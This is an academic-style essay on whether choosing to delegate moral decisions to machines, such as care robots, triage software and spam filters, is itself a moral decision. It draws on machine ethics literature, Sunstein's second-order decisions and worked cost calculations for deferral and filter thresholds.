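# Is Delegating a Moral Decision to a Machine Itself a Moral Decision?

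## Moral decisions, delegation and artificial moral agents

Machine ethics studies how machines ought to behave when they act without a person directing them. It draws on moral philosophy and computer science. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from a larger field that studies how the people who build and use such machines ought to behave. Delegating a moral decision to a machine belongs to both fields, because the machine makes the decision but a person first chose to let it. It is then an open question whether that choice was itself a moral decision, and whether it differed in this respect from the choice to install a spam filter.

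A robot that looks after an elderly woman living alone must decide how often and how insistently to remind her to eat, drink and take her medicine. If she has not moved for some time, it must decide whether to alert her relatives or a medical service, and how long to wait first. These decisions weigh her health against her privacy and her wish to run her own life, and her relatives' worry also counts. Repeating a reminder every ten minutes protects her health but treats her like a child, while dropping the subject after one refusal respects her wishes but may leave her ill. Every setting favours some of these values over others, and the family or care service that switches the robot on has agreed to let it make that trade-off.

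One design would have the robot learn how this woman weighs privacy against risks to her health, and act on her weighting. It would then work as a moral proxy, an extension of her agency. The dissertation *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* compares this with healthcare, where a moral proxy decides for a patient who cannot. The comparison is loose because this robot needs an owner who can still decide how she wants to live and lacks only the physical strength to manage alone. If it couldn't learn her values, it would have to apply someone else's.

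### Tools, advisers and delegates

A moral decision is a choice that affects the interests or claims of others, and in which moral reasons count for or against the options. The stakes can be tiny. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird on the carpet either sucks it up or steers round it, and anyone who thinks it wrong to kill animals without a reason will see this as a moral matter. Ordinary robot vacuums cannot decide between the two on moral grounds, though researchers have tried fitting a prototype with a module that takes animals' lives into account.

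Delegation means authorising another person, or a machine, to settle a question that one could have settled oneself or left to someone else. Many people use machines in morally serious settings without delegating anything. If the woman's daughter sets a pillbox alarm for eight o'clock, the alarm is a tool, because the daughter has settled everything it does. A monitor that reports two missed doses to a nurse is giving advice if the nurse decides whether to ring, and delegation begins when the machine settles whether anybody rings.

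*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes a real program, Corti, that advises emergency call operators. It listens to calls, assesses the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech, and passes the result to the operator. Lives are at stake, but the operator still makes the decision and bears all the responsibility for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take this to show that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without being given a moral role, much as a therapy dog is in a home for the elderly.

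Designers face the same choice when they write software that reasons about ethics. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) asks whether the machine should be the agent or inform another agent. If it reasons on behalf of a person, that person remains the actor and is responsible, but the reasoning may put their interests ahead of everyone else's. If the machine is the agent, it may treat people more even-handedly, but blame is harder to assign because a machine is not bothered by imprisonment. The paper's software lets its user name a person, a family or a business as the agent, but not the machine itself.

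In practice, advice can become delegation. Ben Byford, writing in Poulsen et al., observes that in driving, drones and stock trading, events move too fast for a person to make a considered decision. An operator who has two seconds to overrule a machine, and only the information the machine supplies, is nominally being advised but has in effect delegated the decision.

A person can also delegate some decisions and keep others. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, starts from the principle that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems, and notes that most people let Google Maps pick the route but would hesitate to let the car pick the destination. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models this choice formally. The person deciding whether to delegate weighs her beliefs about the machine's values, the accuracy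 of its beliefs and what it can do that she cannot. To be willing to delegate every decision, she needs nearly perfect agreement in values or, where their values already agree, total trust in the machine's beliefs. Delegating one type of problem can be rational despite a fair amount of disagreement, if the machine is accurate or capable enough to make up for it. People already do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

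Delegators may not be able to choose how much of a moral role passes to the machine, though van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat that role as something people can grant or withhold. Fabio Fossa, replying in Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that Corti is only a support system but thinks that full automation is different. If a task requires moral agency when a human does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role. In his example, society can forbid self-driving cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build some into them, but it cannot automate driving and keep the moral part for humans. A car that stopped whenever a moral question came up would not be autonomous, and few people would want it. Fossa's argument is the stronger one, at least for tasks that machines carry out from start to finish. The daughter who buys a care robot to remind her mother to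 take her tablets also delegates the decision about what to do when her mother refuses, even if she believes she has delegated only the reminders.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes morally relevant features of a situation into account when it decides and acts without direct human input. The term applies whether or not the machine understands those features or bears responsibility for what it does. Machines vary widely in how closely they fit this description. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor ranked them in four levels, a classification that writers on the subject still use.

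Ethical impact agents, the lowest level, are machines whose actions do good or harm whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the demand for exploited children to ride racing camels. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is close, and a cash machine pays out the right sum. Moor says machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus causes a computer to send spam.

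Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor imagined one distributing aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and choosing whom to help first. Full ethical agents make such judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that their mental states are about something. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, which he thought sophisticated enough to be useful and simple enough that they might one day be built.

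Whether the care robot is closer to an implicit or an explicit agent depends on how its makers build it. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, describes a healthcare robot that runs on rules connecting particular facts to particular actions. The programmers chose those rules on the basis of moral principles, but the program doesn't contain the principles, and the robot reasons only about the facts. If the code prescribes two reminders, an hour's wait and then a call to the daughter, the robot is an implicit agent, and the family has in effect handed the decision to the manufacturer. A robot that weighed the woman's refusal against her medical record and her wish for privacy, and reached different decisions on different evenings, would be closer to an explicit agent.

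Game-playing programs give some reason to doubt a possible objection, that the designers decide in both cases. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat some of the world's best professionals, and its programmers could not have anticipated every move. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that such a machine is unpredictable but see no moral problem, because the board confines what it can do. They would have people restrict other complex machines to suitable settings in the same way. In proposing this, they assume that in an unconfined setting the designers would not have settled each case in advance.

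In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 machines that researchers had built or specified. They criticise Moor's ladder because Moor never defines "agent", which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot is one. They use the term "ethical machines" instead. The ladder still has uses, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

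Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two scales: autonomy, which is how far a machine acts without a person operating it, and ethical sensitivity, which is how far it responds to moral considerations. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little sensitivity, which comes entirely from its designer. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has much sensitivity but almost no autonomy. A care robot needs a good deal of both.

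The autonomy scale indicates how much control a delegator has handed over, and the sensitivity scale indicates how much of what matters morally the machine can register. A robot with high autonomy and low sensitivity would still decide whether to call the daughter, but without considering the mother's privacy.

### Weak and strong artificial morality

None of this settles whether a machine could itself be a moral agent. Writers on that question distinguish weak artificial morality from strong. Weak artificial morality is behaviour that meets moral standards, with no claim that the machine has understanding, moral motives or responsibility. Strong artificial morality is full moral agency, including the mental states and answerability that people take moral judgement to require. The entry *artificial moral agents* in a Utrecht glossary of digital ethics draws nearly the same distinction. It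 adds that a weak agent may even follow the same procedures as human agents, so the steps of its reasoning would not distinguish it from them.

Frank and Klincewicz (2016) apply the distinction to engineering in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*. Their strong project is to build moral judgement from human-like mental states, such as beliefs and desires, on the assumption that engineers can create these in a machine. Their weak project is to replicate some of the abilities that people use in moral judgement, without assuming that the results are mental states.

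Both projects face an old dispute about what a moral judgement is. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motivation to avoid it; externalists think this is possible. The test case is psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but do not care. If the care robot classifies leaving the woman on the floor as wrong, but nothing in it resembles concern for her, an externalist could accept this as a moral judgement, while an internalist would say that it only looks like one. Frank and Klincewicz advise engineers that externalism is easier to build on, but grant that this is no evidence that it is true.

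The weak project corresponds closely, but not exactly, to Moor's explicit agents, and the strong project to his full agents. Moor describes explicit agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it, and hopes that robots will one day act on moral understanding, which is more than the weak project promises. He narrows this gap by borrowing Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. Full agents need consciousness and free will, and a machine with beliefs and desires might conceivably lack both.

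Other writers define "artificial moral agent" differently. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) cites a literature survey in which Cervantes and colleagues count any program or robot capable of moral behaviour, or at least of avoiding immoral behaviour. That definition might include a cash machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would exclude it, because they reserve the term for robots that reason morally, without real-time human input, about more than safety and security. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Kenneth Himma, who requires a moral agent to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the standard cases. Arvan does not settle on a definition and uses "artificial moral agent" as a term of art for whatever machines are under discussion. Because the definitions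 differ, two writers can agree about what existing machines do and still disagree about whether any of them are artificial moral agents.

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have made the weak sense less hypothetical. In 2019 Alan Winfield wrote, in Poulsen and colleagues, that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Language models now produce moral assessments of almost any situation a user describes. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) classes them as systems that simulate moral agency without having it, but stresses that their outputs can have profound moral consequences.

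*Black Box Deployed* assumes that these models lack moral agency. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they lack it because a model's outputs have only a borrowed meaning and commit the model to nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if it requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That conclusion depends largely on the condition, and someone with Cervantes's looser definition could reject the condition and call the same models artificial moral agents.

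### Three claims about delegation

With these terms in hand, the position under examination comes to three claims.

1. Delegating a moral decision to a machine is itself a moral decision.
2. Delegating an ordinary AI task, such as spam filtering or recommendation, is not a moral decision, because only efficiency matters there.
3. The contrast between claims 1 and 2 depends on whether the machine's artificial morality is strong or weak.

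Fossa comes close to the first two without quite making either. He says that a human always decides at the outset whether to delegate a task to an autonomous machine, which is a second-order decision about who or what will decide. He adds that it would be naïve to expect people to make this decision on purely moral grounds, but that is a remark about their motives and leaves open whether moral reasons bear on the choice. He also says that automating a task that requires no moral agency creates no need for a moral machine. It does not follow that efficiency is the only consideration, since a factory robot that needs no ethics module may still put somebody out of work.

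It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might accept that the daughter made a moral decision when she bought the robot but deny that spam filtering is any different in kind. O'Reilly's *Automating ethics* takes this view of spam filtering, arguing that blocking a message means deciding what other people can and cannot say. Someone else might accept that the two cases differ but deny that the machine's nature explains the difference, since the mother's health and privacy are at risk whether or not the robot understands what it is doing. A defender of claim 3 has to show that the moral character of the daughter's choice depends on whether she hands the decision to a device that only behaves acceptably or to an agent that can judge and answer for its judgement.

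## Why choosing to delegate a moral decision is itself a moral decision

The daughter who buys a care robot doesn't know what it will do on a particular evening. She can foresee that it will treat her mother differently from the way a visiting carer would. It may ring for help sooner, or give up on the tablets after one refusal. The case for claim 1 starts from this kind of foresight:

1. A choice is a moral decision if it foreseeably settles, at least in part, what treatment other people's interests or claims receive.
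2. Choosing a machine rather than a person to make a moral decision foreseeably changes that treatment.
3. Therefore, choosing to let a machine make a moral decision is itself a moral decision.

Premise 1 requires only general foresight. A hospital that appoints a surgeon cannot know how each operation will go, but if it knew that he drank, it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that he performed the operation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* observes that delegators also choose under uncertainty.

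The premise also doesn't require the delegator to think of the choice as moral. A manager who buys triage software purely on price still helps decide which patients wait. Nor does it imply that the choice is hard or wrong, since a moral decision can be easy and right.

Premise 2 is partly an empirical claim, and some evidence supports it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which machines carried out fully unethical instructions much more readily than human delegates did. An employer who moves a task from a clerk to a program may therefore remove a chance that somebody will refuse. Design choices matter too. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that sets its credit software to avoid risky borrowers even if that means turning away some safe ones. A loan officer might have made exceptions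 for a few of them.

### Delegation as a second-order decision

In *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit developed a general account of choices like the daughter's. People often want to avoid deciding case by case, because it is tiring or because they expect to get it wrong. They make a second-order decision when they choose a strategy for avoiding those on-the-spot decisions or making them easier.

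In a later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) lists eight strategies for handling decisions. A rule settles nearly everything in advance, as when a restaurant bans dogs. A presumption does the same but can be overridden for good reasons, and a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves more to work out later. People can also follow routines, take small reversible steps, use mental shortcuts, simply pick (by tossing a coin, for instance), or delegate the decision.

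Sunstein sorts these by how much thought they take before and at the time of the decision. Rules are "High-Low" because they take a lot of thought to write and little to apply. Picking is "Low-Low" because it takes little thought at either point. Delegation is "Low-High" because the delegator thinks little about the substance and someone else has to work it out later. For example, a husband who leaves the family's investments to his wife passes that work to her.

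A machine fits this scheme awkwardly because nobody agonizes over the decisions it makes. Sunstein allows that delegating to someone who finds the task easy is closer to Low-Low, and for the daughter, delegating to the robot looks like an extreme case of that. For the manufacturer of a rule-based robot, the strategy is High-Low, because its engineers may spend months on rules that the robot then applies mechanically. The engineers still did the hard thinking, but they did it without ever having met the daughter's mother.

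Sunstein argues that people should choose the strategy that minimises the sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs include the time, money, stress, guilt and feelings of responsibility involved in reaching a decision. Error costs depend on the number, size and kind of mistakes that result. He warns that no single scale measures all of this. He also treats a failure of responsibility as a third kind of cost, because people sometimes want to make a decision themselves even if others would make it better.

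Someone who lets a friend choose where to have lunch saves the effort of choosing but also eats the bad meal. When someone delegates a moral decision, one person usually saves the effort and another suffers the errors. The daughter saves herself the worry and the phone calls, while her mother is harmed by any mistakes. Weighing her own convenience against her mother's health and privacy is a moral matter, even if she does it by calculation.

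Sunstein accepts that delegation can be an abdication of responsibility, as when one parent leaves the other to deal with their child's drinking. This is wrong partly because it is unfair to the parent who must cope alone. Leaving the task to a care robot would hardly be unfair to the robot, but the child would have the same complaint whoever or whatever took over.

Engineers choose among similar strategies when they design autonomous systems. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes four ways to handle a machine's moral decisions. A person can stay in control, the machine can reason morally for itself, the machine can choose at random, or designers can build the surroundings so that dilemmas never arise, as with smart highways that control the vehicles on them. The highway works like one of Sunstein's rules, and random choice is a form of picking.

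Designing a car to choose at random between two possible victims is itself a deliberate choice, although Dignum reports the view that randomness is an elegant way to avoid making one when both options are wrong. Random choice gives each person an equal chance, and someone had to think that fairer than, say, sparing the younger. Sunstein gives a similar reason for choosing jurors by lottery, which he calls the fairest way to share an unwelcome duty.

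*The Start Button Problem* (2025) questions whether "delegation" is the right word. It argues that delegating normally involves some acceptance by the other party, and a program can neither accept nor refuse, so pressing its start button is closer to activating it. If this is right, the daughter has activated the robot rather than delegated to it, but this doesn't weaken the argument for claim 1. A nurse who accepts a job takes on part of the responsibility for doing it. If the robot accepts nothing, only the daughter and the manufacturer have agreed to anything.

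### When a person and a machine would reach the same verdict

So far the argument has relied on differences in outcome, but suppose there are none. Two patients with the same illness and insurance policy apply for cover for a treatment that might save their lives. A doctor reads one patient's file, thinks it over and refuses, while a program rejects the other patient's application. The program's decision would match the doctor's in every case, including the ones the doctor gets wrong. Premise 2 now looks false, because choosing the program doesn't change who gets treated. Is there still a moral reason to prefer either the doctor or the program?

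Susienka thinks that delegating a life-altering decision to a machine can wrong the person it affects, even when the verdict is correct. Her objection is therefore separate from the worry that nobody will answer for mistakes. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people are owed simply as moral agents. In her view, a person facing such a decision deserves to have someone "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the judgement for that particular person with an awareness of what it will do to their life. A program can't do this, and neither can a clerk who reads out its result. Doctors and judges have a special duty to bear this weight because of their roles.

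If she is right, premise 2 still holds because it mentions claims. The two patients' interests suffer equally, but the second patient also had a claim to a human being's judgement, which the insurer didn't meet.

Some of Susienka's other reasons do less well on this test. She says that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them in a few respects. But doctors also base a prognosis on studies of other patients, and a program that always agrees with the doctor must somehow track every detail that changes the doctor's mind. She also argues, following the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, that judges who have to apply a law to real defendants keep asking whether the law is a good one. That is a strong reason to keep judges, but it is an argument from outcomes, because it concerns the quality of future laws, and the test assumes equal outcomes only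 in present cases. Her worry that citizens who outsource such decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society is also an argument from outcomes.

Recognition respect is therefore the main reason that passes the test, but it applies only if the human bears the moral weight of the decision. An insurance doctor who refuses one claim a minute, like the machine, bears no moral weight, so his patients gain nothing from his being human. Having him sign off on the program's decisions may not help. Susienka doubts that people in that position would often overrule the machine, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

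The literature on second-order decisions is mostly about costs, but it also includes the idea that it can matter who decides. In the working paper that preceded their article, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) note that people often think it important to face a decision themselves even though another strategy would work better. Elected officials sometimes refuse to hand a question to people who know more about it, because voters gave the job to them.

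Someone who believes that only outcomes matter can reject all of this and say that there is no moral reason to prefer one office to the other, so choosing between them is not a moral decision. Granting this barely weakens claim 1, because no real delegator can know in advance that a doctor and a program will agree every time. An insurer who buys the program risks other people's lives by relying on evidence that it works, and has to decide how much evidence is enough.

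Reasons about who decides can also favour the machine. A patient may prefer that no stranger read his psychiatric history, and an insurer that chose the program to spare him this would be acting on a moral reason. Claim 1 holds if moral reasons bear on the choice, whether they favour the machine or a person.

### Declining to delegate

The argument applies equally to people who refuse to delegate, because if choosing a machine over a person changes how others are treated, the reverse choice does too. Susienka mentions the view that people sometimes do one another a disservice by not turning to the machine, though she argues for caution.

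*Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2023) gives reasons to think that humans will sometimes make worse moral decisions than machines. One example is kidney exchange, where AI already helps to match donors with patients. Even finding the largest possible number of transplants is a hard computational problem, and the people running the exchange may also want to consider patients' ages, their health or whether they have dependants. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but there are usually far too many possible matchings for people to review, so software has to discard most of them first. Without any moral reasoning, the software might discard the best one. Human matchers may also be biased or take bribes.

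Suppose a hospital board keeps having staff, rather than software, match kidneys to patients, and fewer patients get kidneys as a result. The board has made a moral decision even though it changed nothing. It may have good reasons, such as the software having learned from biased records, but it owes an explanation to the patients who would otherwise have had a transplant.

Sometimes a person has no time to decide. If an accident happens right in front of a self-driving car, the car must brake hard or swerve, and either could hurt someone. As Conitzer acknowledges, the real alternative to letting the car decide is to keep such cars off the road. That choice would also affect other people, including those who can't drive.

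Conitzer doesn't claim that the benefits of automation outweigh the risks in any of these cases, and he gives no figures comparing human and machine performance. He also warns that when people use a machine for its speed, no human has time to review the decision, so nothing inherently limits how bad the consequences can be. His examples support the modest conclusion that refusing to delegate also needs a moral justification.

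This is a problem for anyone who favors human deciders out of respect for the people affected. If human judges pass more wrong sentences than a program would, a court that keeps them makes some defendants serve those sentences so that everyone can have a human judge. Having a human judge may be worth a few errors, but it is hard to believe that it's worth a great many, and a defendant facing life in prison might well prefer the more accurate program. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave the limits of that right to public debate.

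### Does the argument make almost every choice moral?

Premise 1 seems very broad. Hiring a nurse foreseeably affects how a patient fares, and buying a car affects the pedestrians it might hit. If these are moral decisions, perhaps nearly every decision is, which would make claim 1 trivial.

Many everyday choices are moral decisions, and there is no harm in saying so. Hiring a nurse is one, and a family that takes the cheapest applicant without checking her references has done something wrong. Buying a car is another, to the extent that some models are more dangerous to other people, though choosing its colour normally isn't. People rarely call hiring a nurse or buying a car a moral decision because the moral reasons are usually weak or all favour the same option, and people notice those reasons only when something goes wrong.

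The premise also doesn't imply that all these choices are equally serious. Sunstein has a friend who hates choosing restaurants and asks him to do it. That is delegation, as is leaving a spouse to handle a child's drinking, but almost nobody's interests depend on the choice of restaurant. Whether a choice is a moral one at all is a separate question from how much care it calls for, which depends on what other people stand to lose.

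One limit of claim 1 is that it applies to people as well as machines. Hiring a nurse who will decide when to call the doctor is also a moral decision, for the same reason. But the family settles more in advance when it buys a rule-based robot than when it hires a nurse. A nurse can object to her instructions, ring the daughter for advice, or notice that tonight's refusal is out of character, so the family can hire her with only a rough idea of what she will do. With the robot, any situation its makers failed to provide for remains uncovered until someone updates the software.

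However, using premise 1 in this broad form to prove claim 1 makes claim 2 harder to defend. The premise does not exempt tasks that people call ordinary, such as spam filtering, which also determines whose messages get through.

### Can the choice to delegate be delegated too?

A hospital might let software decide which of its decisions to automate. If claim 1 is true, adopting that software is a moral decision. The hospital could hand that decision to a consultant, but that would be another moral decision, and so on. This regress might seem to show that claim 1 is absurd, or that people can escape the moral decision by passing it along enough times.

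Claim 1 is that delegating is a moral decision, and people can make moral decisions without first deciding how to decide. The first worry misreads the claim as requiring every decision to have an earlier decision about how to make it, in which case nobody could ever begin. Sunstein observes that many second-order decisions are quick judgements, and that some would be too burdensome to deliberate over fully. The chain of delegations therefore starts with someone who chose without first deciding how to choose.

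The second worry is more practical, because delegates do pass decisions on. Sunstein points out that when Congress asks the president to make a hard choice, the president often gives it to a commission. With machines, a popular way to pass on a moral question is to let the public settle it by training the machine on many people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choice. Someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure will combine them. Two reasonable procedures can produce different winners from the same votes, so choosing between them is itself a moral decision.

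In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones. She ties moral responsibility to original decisions and argues that only moral agents should make them. The decision to put a machine in charge is a good candidate for an original decision in her sense.

Even if the chain always ends with a person, that person may have decided very little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people tend to accept decisions without scrutiny, and that this gets riskier when AI agents pass tasks along a complex chain. The human at the top may keep nominal authority but lose any moral connection to the result. This is a problem for premise 1, which requires foresight, because someone who starts a long chain of AI agents may have no idea what the last one will do. But she can foresee that she won't know, and choosing to expose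 other people to an unknown risk is also a moral decision.

### What people still decide when software routes the cases

Some software already automates the choice of who decides. In "learning to defer", a program either answers each case or passes it to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) contrasts this with an older method, rejection learning, which trains the model in isolation. A model trained that way may hand over cases it finds hard even if the person does no better with them. Learning to defer instead trains the model to improve the results of the whole system, including the person's decisions. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) do this with a classifier that gives answers and a "rejector" that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. The system learns the expert's strengths and weaknesses from samples of her past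 decisions.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best possible routing rule for the simplest version, in which every mistake costs 1 and every right answer costs nothing. Let *x* be what the program knows about a case, *y* the right answer and *h* the person's answer. If the program answers, its expected cost is its chance of being wrong, which is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest answer. If it defers, the expected cost is the person's chance of being wrong. It should therefore defer when

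$$P(h = y \mid x) > \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The program passes the case to a person when that person is more likely to be right than the program's best guess. This can happen even if the program uses its data perfectly, because the person may have information that the data don't include. For example, an operator who telephones the elderly woman can hear whether she sounds confused.

It is a large assumption that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a care service uses a program to judge whether people who have stopped moving are asleep or have fallen. In 100 cases that the program can't tell apart, 80 people are asleep and 20 have fallen. The program's best guess is "asleep" every time, so it is wrong 20 times. A human operator who rings each person misses only 2 falls but sends help needlessly 23 times, so she is wrong 25 times. Under the simple rule, the program keeps all 100 cases because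 it makes fewer mistakes, and all 20 people who have fallen go without help.

Now suppose that the service counts a missed fall as ten times worse than a needless visit. The program would do best by sending help every time, for a penalty of 80 from 80 needless visits. The operator's penalty is 43 (2 missed falls at 10 each, plus 23 needless visits), so she gets the cases. If a missed fall counts as thirty times worse, her penalty rises to 83 and the program gets the cases back, this time sending someone to every address. The program and the operator are as good at telling sleep from a fall as before. The only change is in how bad the service considers a missed fall, which is a moral judgement somebody had to make.

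Besides the error costs that people must set, the routing rule reflects a view about whether it matters who decides. The simple rule treats a right answer as equally good whether it comes from a person or a program, so using it in effect rejects Susienka's view. A designer who agreed with her could add a penalty for every case that no human judges. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes systems that attach a separate cost to each expert in each case. That cost could include such a penalty, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

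People also supply the "right answers" from which the program learns. Some of these are matters of fact, such as whether someone has fallen, but whether an insurer should refuse a treatment is partly a moral question, and a program trained on past refusals reproduces the moral views of whoever made them. The care service could ask its clients to vote on the error costs, but Baum and Slavkovik's questions about whose votes count and how to combine them would come up again. Somebody at the service also has to switch the system on, and in doing so either accepts the error costs it came with or sets new ones.

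## The view that ordinary AI tasks raise only questions of efficiency

A care service that decides how much worse a missed fall is than a needless visit is making a moral judgement. A spam filter can also make two kinds of mistake, blocking a genuine message or letting junk through, but few people would call installing one a moral decision. According to claim 2, the only thing to ask about a machine that does ordinary tasks such as spam filtering and recommendation is how well and how cheaply it does them.

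Spam filtering is the best example for a defender of this claim because it seems to have five features that leave only efficiency to discuss:

1. People agree on the goal, which is to get rid of junk mail and keep everything else.
2. Success is measurable. Anyone can count the junk that gets through and the genuine messages that don't.
3. Errors are small and reversible. The user can delete a stray advertisement in a second and fetch a genuine message back from the spam folder.
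4. The user consents to the filter and bears most of the cost of its errors.
5. The system weighs no competing values. It only estimates whether a message is spam.

The most important of these features is that only the user bears the consequences. A choice that affects only the person who makes it falls outside the definition of a moral decision. Suppose a novelist lets a program tidy her old drafts and it deletes a good chapter. The loss may be large and permanent, but she risked only her own work. Small, reversible errors make a moral decision less serious, and an agreed goal with a measurable result makes it easier to get right, but a decision with these features is still a moral one if other people have something at stake. Claim 2 therefore depends mainly on whether anyone besides the user has something at stake.

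### How a spam filter sets its threshold

In 2000, when learned spam filters were new, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested one in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. The filter uses messages people have already sorted to work out how often particular words, such as "adult", occur in spam and in genuine mail. It then combines these frequencies into a probability *p* that a new message is spam. Someone has to decide how high *p* must be before the filter blocks the message, and that decision depends on how much harm errors would do.

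Let *L* be the cost of blocking a legitimate message and *S* the cost of delivering a spam message. If the program blocks the message, it makes a mistake only if the message is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it delivers the message, the expected cost is *pS*. Blocking is cheaper when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{L+S}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as bad as delivering spam, the threshold is 9/10.

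If the filter scores 1,000 messages at 0.95 and its scores are accurate, 950 are spam and 50 are legitimate. With *L* = 9 and *S* = 1, the threshold is 0.90 and the filter blocks all of them. The user misses 50 legitimate messages, a total loss of 450, but delivering everything would have meant a loss of 950. With *L* = 99 and *S* still 1, the threshold is 0.99 and the filter delivers all 1,000. The user has to delete 950 spam messages, a loss of 950, but blocking everything would have meant a loss of 4,950. The filter recognises spam equally well in both cases, so whether blocking these messages is efficient depends on the values somebody sets for *L* and *S*.

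Some filters can be compared without deciding how bad each kind of error is. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues ran several filters on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. Their percentages imply that the best learned filter in one test caught about 396 spam messages and wrongly blocked about 4 legitimate ones. The keyword patterns in Outlook 2000, a popular email program, caught about 255 and wrongly blocked about 35. Anyone who dislikes both kinds of error should prefer the learned filter, no matter how she weighs them. A defender of claim 2 can fairly call this choice a pure question of efficiency.

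But the question of whether to use a filter at all usually does depend on the costs. Another of their filters caught 74% of the spam, and about 99% of what it blocked really was spam. That works out at roughly 125 spam messages delivered and 4 legitimate ones blocked. Androutsopoulos and colleagues scored each filter by dividing the cost of having no filter by the cost of having this one, so that any score above 1 means the filter is worth using. If a lost message is 9 times as bad as a delivered spam, this filter scores

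$$\frac{481}{9 \times 4 + 125} \approx 3$$

and cuts the user's costs to a third. If a lost message is 999 times as bad, the score drops to about 0.12, and she would be more than eight times better off without it. The filter made the same mistakes on the same messages in both cases.

### The user's convenience and the sender's

A defender of claim 2 can reply that *L* and *S* measure the user's own convenience. A lawyer waiting to hear from clients sets *L* high, and a student who rarely opens his email sets it low. Neither is making a moral decision, any more than someone choosing an alarm clock's volume is.

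The early research partly supports this reply, because it ties the ratio to what happens to blocked mail. If the filter deletes it, a ratio of 999 is reasonable, since most users would find losing a genuine message unacceptable. If the filter only flags suspicious messages in the inbox, a ratio of 1 is reasonable, because neither error causes much trouble. On this view, a designer chooses the ratio by judging how much trouble each error causes.

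But some of the inconvenience falls on other people. Androutsopoulos and colleagues also consider a filter that returns each blocked message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address. The sender must answer a riddle, for example by putting the capital of France in the subject line, so that spam robots can't use the address. For this filter they suggest a ratio of 9, to allow for the sender's extra work, and add that a ratio of 1 might do for a recipient who doesn't care about that work. Whether the recipient ought to care is a moral question, and she can't set the ratio without taking a position on it.

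Suppose a wrongly blocked message does 4 units of harm to the recipient and 20 to the sender, while a delivered spam message does 1 unit of harm to the recipient. If the recipient counts only harm to herself, her threshold for blocking is 4/5, or 0.80. If she also counts harm to the sender, it is 24/25, or 0.96. Blocking the 1,000 messages scored at 0.95, between the two thresholds, is efficient for her because it spares her 950 units of harm from spam and causes her only 200 from missed messages. It is inefficient overall because it does 1,000 units of harm to the 50 genuine senders, which exceeds her net gain of 750.

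The defender may say that strangers have no right to her attention. That is a good answer for a private inbox, since people throw away letters unread and nobody accuses them of wronging the senders, but it is a much worse one for a benefits office. If the office sets a low threshold to save its staff time, a claimant whose form goes to the spam folder may miss a deadline, even though he was entitled to have the office read it. The two inboxes differ in what their senders are owed, and the filter's mathematics does not capture that difference.

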